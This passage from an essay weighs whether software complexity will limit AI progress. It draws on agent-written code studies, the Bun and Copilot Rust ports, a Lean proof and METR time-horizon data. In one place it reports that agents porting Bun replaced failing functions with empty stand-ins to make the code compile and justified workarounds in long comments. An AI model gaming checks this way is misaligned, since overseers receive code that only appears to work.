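Agents seem to duplicate existing code more than people do. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied 617 proposed changes to crewAI, an open-source project with many contributions from agents. They used a language model to represent every function as a list of numbers, then measured how closely each new function resembled any existing one. They scored each change by its closest match, on a scale where 1 means identical. Agents' changes averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153.

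Averages this low suggest that many changes scored close to zero, possibly because they added no functions. Part of the gap may therefore exist because agents add functions more often, not because they copy more when they do. But Carlini also noticed duplicate code in his compiler and assigned one agent to merge it. Human reviewers may not notice duplication. In a wider set of Python projects, they commented on agents' changes in a slightly friendlier tone than on people's. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that reviewers were missing duplicates, though tone is weak evidence of what a reviewer noticed.

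A larger 2026 study, described in The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling*, examined more than 300,000 AI-written changes to over 6,000 public projects. Over 15% added at least one problem that an automatic checker could detect. Almost nine in ten of these problems were *code smells*, signs of poor structure in code that still works. Whether 15% is high is hard to tell without the rate for human programmers on similar work.

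*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods and hypotheses before there are any results. The researchers plan to select issues that programmers resolved before 2021 from a pool of 628,000 recorded issues, have three AI models resolve them again, and compare how technical debt builds up over successive releases. They expect it to build up faster in the agents' versions.

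Their answer may still not show how much work the code takes to maintain, because they will measure debt with automatic checkers, and a program can have many code smells yet be easy for an agent to change. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity in an agent's code didn't predict failure on the next task. Pan and colleagues found the same for six properties of an agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity.

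### Rewriting Bun and the Copilot software

Programmers have long warned against rewriting a working program from scratch. In 2000 the software writer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). A rewrite may take years, during which users get nothing new.

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he moved the code to Rust in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

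Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and tried it on three files. About 64 agents then translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. None of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors. The agents divided these up and fixed them, then worked through the failing tests. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year.

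The agents took the kind of shortcut that Lanier had predicted. When told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They also added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and this stopped within a few hours.

A *port* like this one moves a program to another language without changing what it does, and it suits agents because the old program supplies the tests. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version, making almost 1.4 million checks on Linux. Someone writing a new program has to decide what it should do in each odd case, which is much of Brooks's essential complexity. In a port, the old program already contains those decisions, and an agent unsure about one can run the old version to find out. Carlini had used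 GCC in a similar way.

Willison (2026) quotes a programmer who ported part of a JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks. The old and new versions had to produce identical output, byte for byte. The port came to about 25,000 lines and caused no known regressions (old functions that stop working). Another programmer, Julien Danjou, calls a port "a translation, not a reinvention", and thinks that rewriting a project from scratch can still easily kill it.

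Even a very large set of tests misses some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions in Bun, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code checked a condition and added a file to a list in the same step. The similar-looking Rust command runs only in test versions, so the released version stopped adding the file. The Rust version also fixed 128 old bugs. After one test built the same small project 2,000 times, the Zig version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version 0.6.

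GitHub took a more gradual approach when it ported the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that the port produced more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in AI use. The engineer Stephen Toub led the work and colleagues reviewed it, but nobody read every line. The team merged the code in 128 stages and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The stages averaged about 6,250 lines each. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

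| Project | Lines produced | Time | Cost of AI use | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 | 2 weeks | $20,000 | 20 cents |
| Bun | 780,000 | 11 days | $165,000 | 21 cents |
| Copilot software | 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | 15 cents |

The cost per line didn't rise with size, although the largest project was eight times as big as the smallest. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because the projects used different models, the two largest were ports, and the figures leave out salaries. The accounts also come from companies that sell coding agents.

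Speed removes one of the main obstacles the IRS faced, because little finished work goes out of date in 11 days. But the IRS has no set of 1.4 million checks that describes what its old code does, so an agent would first have to work that out.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A proof far longer than either port needs almost no maintenance. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

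Size alone did not make this proof unmanageable. It has more than twenty times as many lines as the Rust version of Bun, and no person could have read it in a day. It succeeded because Lean's checker tests every step and because the statement it proves is fixed, so no users ask for new functions and nobody has to add anything. Keeping it working with future versions of Lean will take some upkeep, but the theorem stays proved either way.

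A second version, posted on 25 November, has 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, which he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The second version is about 220 times shorter, so more than 99% of the original lines weren't needed to prove the result. In Brooks's terms, those lines were accidental complexity, and they were a larger share than the Multics programmers removed in the 1960s. So the length of the first version was a poor guide to how hard the theorem is to prove.

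People usually can't shrink a program this safely. A proof checker can confirm that a shortened proof still proves the same statement, but a programmer who removes 99% of a payroll program can only check the result by running its tests. For software with a full specification, computer-checked proofs like those Claude wrote for open-source libraries could offer similar assurance.

### Do agents bring the limit closer or push it back?

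The Next Web's article argues that complexity limits how much work people can hand over to AI. Somebody has to understand a program to change it safely, and agents produce code much faster than people can understand it. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need about two working years to read the Rust version of Bun, which Sumner thought would take three person-years to write. On this view, agents make a team faster at writing code but no better at upkeep. In the upkeep model, such a team reaches the same limit sooner.

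The article also cites a trial that the research group METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on large projects they knew well, expecting AI tools to save them about a fifth of their time. The tools slowed them down by nearly as much. Those tools were far weaker than today's, and METR's later data may show a speedup. The trial is therefore better evidence that programmers misjudge how much AI tools help them than that agents can't help with complex code.

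The opposite view is that agents also do the upkeep. If they took over nine-tenths of it, the limit in the upkeep model would rise tenfold. Bun's team already works partly this way. A program feeds random inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock and sends any failure to Claude, which proposes a fix for people to review. Rewriting has also become fast enough to be a form of maintenance, because a team that can replace a tangled program in weeks doesn't have to keep it for forty years. Engineer's Codex lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies that have recently rewritten large programs or started to.

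So far the evidence favours this more optimistic view for programs with thorough tests. SWE-Maintain suggests that where tests are thin, agents build on their own mistakes and rarely repair them. Few organisations have tests as thorough as Bun's. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

Several measurements could show which view is right for a given kind of program.

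| What to measure | If agents bring the limit closer | If agents push it back | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of similar changes as an agent-written program grows | Rises steeply | Stays level or rises slowly | Success gap grew from 4.0 to 7.2 points between the second and third tasks |
| Share of inherited failures that agents repair | Stays low even when they can see the tests | Rises when they can see the tests | 1.9% when they couldn't |
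| Time people need to find a fault in agents' code | Longer than in human code | Similar, or agents find it themselves | Neither Patel's nor Pan's team measured it |
| Upkeep of Bun and the Copilot software over several years | Rises above that of the old versions | Falls below it | Both ports date from 2026 |

Researchers would have to use the same model throughout when they measure how much work changes take, since a better model could hide a growing maintenance burden. They would also need sequences of perhaps fifty tasks instead of three, on programs with hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

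Carlini's compiler would make an easier test, because its source code is public and its gaps are well documented. Researchers could give the same 100,000 lines to each new model and ask it to add the missing 16-bit code, assembler and linker without breaking anything. If newer models succeed, the stall was due to the limits of Opus 4.6. If they fail but can write a complete compiler from scratch, the old code is holding them back.

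## What does the record imply for forecasts of AI progress and reliability?

Nobody who warned that complexity would stop AI made a formal forecast. Vinge's 2007 list of symptoms comes closest, and it could still come true, because he pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

### Vinge's symptoms in late 2026

Vinge expected demand for advanced hardware to fall because nobody could write software to exploit it. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, and growth may still be slowing, though Epoch AI doesn't consider the evidence for that statistically significant. Even at the slower rate, demand for new capacity doubles about every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly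 $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Demand could still collapse for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. If investors stopped covering the difference, chip orders would fall even if the software worked well.

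Vinge's first symptom was that creating software would remain a job for software engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's code was above 80% as of May 2026, but people still decide what to build.

| Symptom | Late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software remains a job for software engineering | AI writes most code at some companies, under human direction | Partly right |
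| Projects that exploit new hardware fail more and more spectacularly | Large failures continue, but the biggest users of new hardware are AI models that work | Mostly wrong |
| Owners have to walk away from some failures | This still happens, as it did before 2007 | Right, but weak evidence |
| Large automatic systems fail spectacularly | One faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, but nothing like his mid-air collision has happened | Partly right |
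| Demand for advanced hardware falls | It is growing fast | Wrong |
| Materials research stagnates for lack of new computers | New computers kept arriving, so the supposed cause is absent | No sign of it |
| Storage is the last hardware to stagnate | Processors haven't stagnated | Can't be scored yet |
| Very large databases lack software to exploit them | Language models learn from huge collections of text | Mostly wrong |
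| Strong AI fails to arrive | AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics but doesn't surpass people at everything | Mostly wrong |

The last score depends on the standard used. Vinge defined the Singularity by creatures that surpass humans in "every intellectual and creative dimension", and no AI system does that yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

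The record also counts against Vinge's logarithmic law. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. (Vladimir Nesov noted in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that the largest models may have used more.) So software has done much more than trail behind hardware. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms, and this makes it hard to separate the contributions of hardware and software.

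### Forecasts that expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

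| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
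| AI solves a problem such as one of the Millennium problems in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026, with the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still too low, and he gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he guessed that future progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

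Other scorecards are less one-sided. In Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for a test of simple computer use was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the boldest public predictions. By August, four of the five predictions it could settle had failed, including predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that hospitals would soon not need radiologists. Because the site selects bold predictions, its failure rate doesn't represent forecasters in general.

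People tended to expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in workplaces, although revenue is an exception. Lowering the test forecasts to account for software complexity would have made them less accurate. But progress might still have been faster without that complexity.

### How rising difficulty enters a forecast

A forecast can allow for rising difficulty without assuming a ceiling. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* means getting the same performance from half the computing power. Let *R* be the research effort. A common model is

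growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here *λ* describes how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. *β* describes how fast progress gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If *R* stays constant, each doubling of *A* takes 2^β times as long as the last, which is 32% longer if *β* is 0.4 and 62% longer if it is 0.7. This slowdown is like the one in Turski's model of program growth.

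If AI does the research and *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *λ* | *β* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 11 years |
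| 0.5 | 0.5 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 15% longer | 20 years | 101 years |

Research gets harder in every row. The growing supply of AI researchers more than makes up for this in the first row but not in the last. A modest difference in the estimate of *β* therefore changes the time to a millionfold gain from 11 years to a century. The growth in the first row can't continue forever, because the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 15 years, and some physical limit would stop it first.

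The weakest assumption is that research effort rises as fast as *A*. Research also needs computers for experiments and people to make decisions. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that tools that make engineers at an AI company 1.6 times as fast make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work and labour is only one input. If *R* rises as *A* to the power *s*, doublings get shorter only when *s* is greater than β/λ, which is 0.8 with the first row's values. Chip supply therefore matters even to someone who expects software to improve itself.

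### What researchers have measured

*λ* and *β* are hard to measure separately, but their ratio decides whether doublings get shorter or longer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate it:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

When R and A both grow steadily, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so *r* equals λ/β. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1. In the table, *r* is 1.25 in the first row and 0.71 in the last.

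Small changes in the data can move *r* across the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, *r* is 1.2 when research inputs grow 2.5-fold a year (ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5), but 0.8 when they grow fourfold. People can reasonably disagree about the inputs, because measuring them requires combining researchers, AI agents and computers into one number.

Davidson examines a bias in the numerator that arises because some algorithms help more when a company uses more computing power, so part of the measured gain comes from larger training runs. In his made-up example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks this bias is probably small in practice, but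 in his example it would reduce *r* by about a quarter, enough to turn 1.25 into 0.95. He asks AI companies to publish the data needed to estimate the bias properly. Until they do, outsiders can't be confident whether *r* is above or below 1.

A more direct approach is to check whether AI progress has already sped up, as METR did at Anthropic with access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent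 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A pseudonymous writer gives another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. If so, the jump was a one-time event and is little evidence about whether AI is speeding up research. Another acceleration without a new training method would favour METR's explanation.

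Experiments can avoid this ambiguity, though so far only on a small scale. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using Claude Opus 4.6 with people using the newer Fable 5 as they tried to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure.

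### Naam and Gwern on designing minds

Ramez Naam's argument for slow progress amounts to assuming a high *β*. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a mind about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Each later generation would be less intelligent than the one before.

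The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and get 100%. The example also contradicts itself, since the same rule would have prevented the team from building an AI twice as intelligent as they were.

Naam's follow-up post has a better version, in which an AI keeps working on its own improvement. If its research speed is proportional to its intelligence and the difficulty rises with the square of its intelligence, the model matches the earlier formula with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 2. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so intelligence grows in a straight line. If difficulty rises with the cube, each doubling takes four times as long as the last. Naam was arguing against an AI that becomes godlike "in the blink of an eye", and these curves rule that out, but intelligence keeps increasing in both cases.

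Gwern's main objection to the second version is that Naam holds resources fixed. An AI that gets less from each unit of computing power can use more units. Gwern compares this with brains. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and probably gets less from each additional neuron, yet humans went to the Moon.

He also thinks Naam exaggerates the difficulty by asking for perfect answers. The work of finding the shortest route through a set of cities can grow exponentially with the number of cities, but people have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Naam's own example was chemistry, where exact simulation is also impossibly slow. AlphaFold 2, a learned model, later predicted protein shapes well without such simulation.

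Finally, a small advantage may matter a lot. Gwern calculates that a chess program rated 476 points above the strongest human player would score about 94% per game and win 99.8% of five-game matches. So even if each increase in intelligence is smaller than the last, the effects may not shrink.

These replies defeat the claim that steep difficulty makes advanced AI unimportant. They are weaker against the claim that progress will be slow, because Gwern doesn't estimate how steep the difficulty is or how quickly an AI could obtain more computers. Naam also assumes the steepness, using squares and cubes, rather than estimating it, and we can choose between them only by measuring *r*.

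### What a time horizon measures

A model may keep getting more capable and still fail too often to be trusted. METR's *time horizons* are the best-known way to measure both capability and reliability. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model has an even chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person 12 hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

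METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew just over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that by early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. These figures show no sign of a complexity limit, although METR has only estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks.

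The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to hand over without review. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 6 hours 34 minutes and 55 minutes.

### Ord's constant failure rate

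In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why models do worse on longer tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If its 50% horizon is *H*, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

2^(−t/H)

This is the compounding formula for a chain of very short steps. It implies that the horizon for success rate *p* is H · log₂(1/p), where H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

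The table compares this with the curve through METR's two figures for Opus 4.6. METR's curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length, so two points are enough to determine it.

| Success rate | Horizon in Ord's model | Horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 18 minutes |
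| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

The 19-second figure is unreliable, because a few badly worded tasks or faulty tests could cause a 1% failure rate. But the gap at 80% comes from METR's own results. Opus 4.6 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its performance on long ones.

One likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. Suppose a model always fails 15% of tasks, however short, and has a constant failure rate per unit of task length on the rest. Its 80% horizon is then about a ninth of its 50% horizon, which is close to the measured ratios of a seventh and a tenth. Such a model would never reach 99% success on a random mixture of tasks. A user who learned to recognise the impossible 15% and gave them to people could get much better results from the same model.

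If the ratio between horizons stays the same, higher reliability arrives a fixed number of doublings later. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or a year at 3.6 months per doubling. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind, or 22 months. So for most office work, a reliability limit may only mean a delay of a few years. For an aircraft's standard of one failure in a billion, the delay would be about 29 doublings, or nearly nine years if the trend lasted that long. Testers would still have no practical way to confirm that a system met that standard.

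Time horizons also leave out work whose results are hard to check. METR's November update included some of this work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

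### Does deployment lag behind capability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even fast progress in AI would change the economy slowly. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work. The last step depends on habits, laws and training, which better models don't speed up much. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners only used them to replace the steam engine. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned factories around small motors at each machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because people will want evidence of reliability first.

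Several findings since then support them. Todd, who is far more bullish than they are, agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment yet. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

A rough calculation shows why reviewing matters so much. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a fraction *v* of the time needed to do the job oneself, and that when the agent fails, a person has to do the whole job. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average time per job is

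v + (1 − p)

When *v* is 0.3, an agent that succeeds half the time reduces the work to 80% of what it was. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time reduces it to 50%, and a perfect agent still leaves 30%, because somebody checks every job. Better models can't make this team more than about 3.3 times as fast unless people check less or check faster. Automatic tests lower *v* directly, which is why thoroughly tested programs like Bun benefit most from agents.

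Other evidence suggests that adoption can be fast. OpenAI and Anthropic earned revenue sooner than superforecasters expected. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though that measures the amount of code and not what the code can do.

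Mathematicians and programmers can start using AI on their own and have good ways to check the results, while a tax agency or a hospital has neither advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore fits large institutions better than it fits individual experts. Experts with plenty of money and few rules to follow do most AI research, so a forecast that AI will transform tax collection slowly could be right even if AI research speeds up a great deal.

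### When is history a fair guide?

People have predicted since 1968 that programs can't grow beyond a certain size, and later programs went far beyond the sizes that worried them. The history of software is therefore a fair guide when somebody makes this prediction about AI. It also still applies to organisations, because an agency that can't decide what it wants will have the same trouble with AI agents as it had with contractors.

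History is much less useful for predicting dates. Microsoft recovered from its stall in about two years, the FAA took more than thirty, and the IRS still hasn't replaced its master file. Engineers usually get past such limits, but a forecast for 2030 depends on whether that takes two years or thirty.

Past recoveries were slow partly because human engineers took years to train and new methods such as information hiding took decades to spread. AI agents moved Bun to another language in 11 days, so stalls in well-tested programs may now be much shorter. But programmers in the past could count on enormous improvements in hardware, and AI researchers will have less of that help if growth in chip capacity keeps slowing.

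Programmers never found a general way to know what a program should do when nobody can write down the right answer, as with missile defence. METR's results suggest that current models have a similar weakness, since they improve fastest on work with checkable answers. Past success in building larger programs is therefore better evidence about AI that writes compilers and proofs than about AI that decides which research is worth doing.
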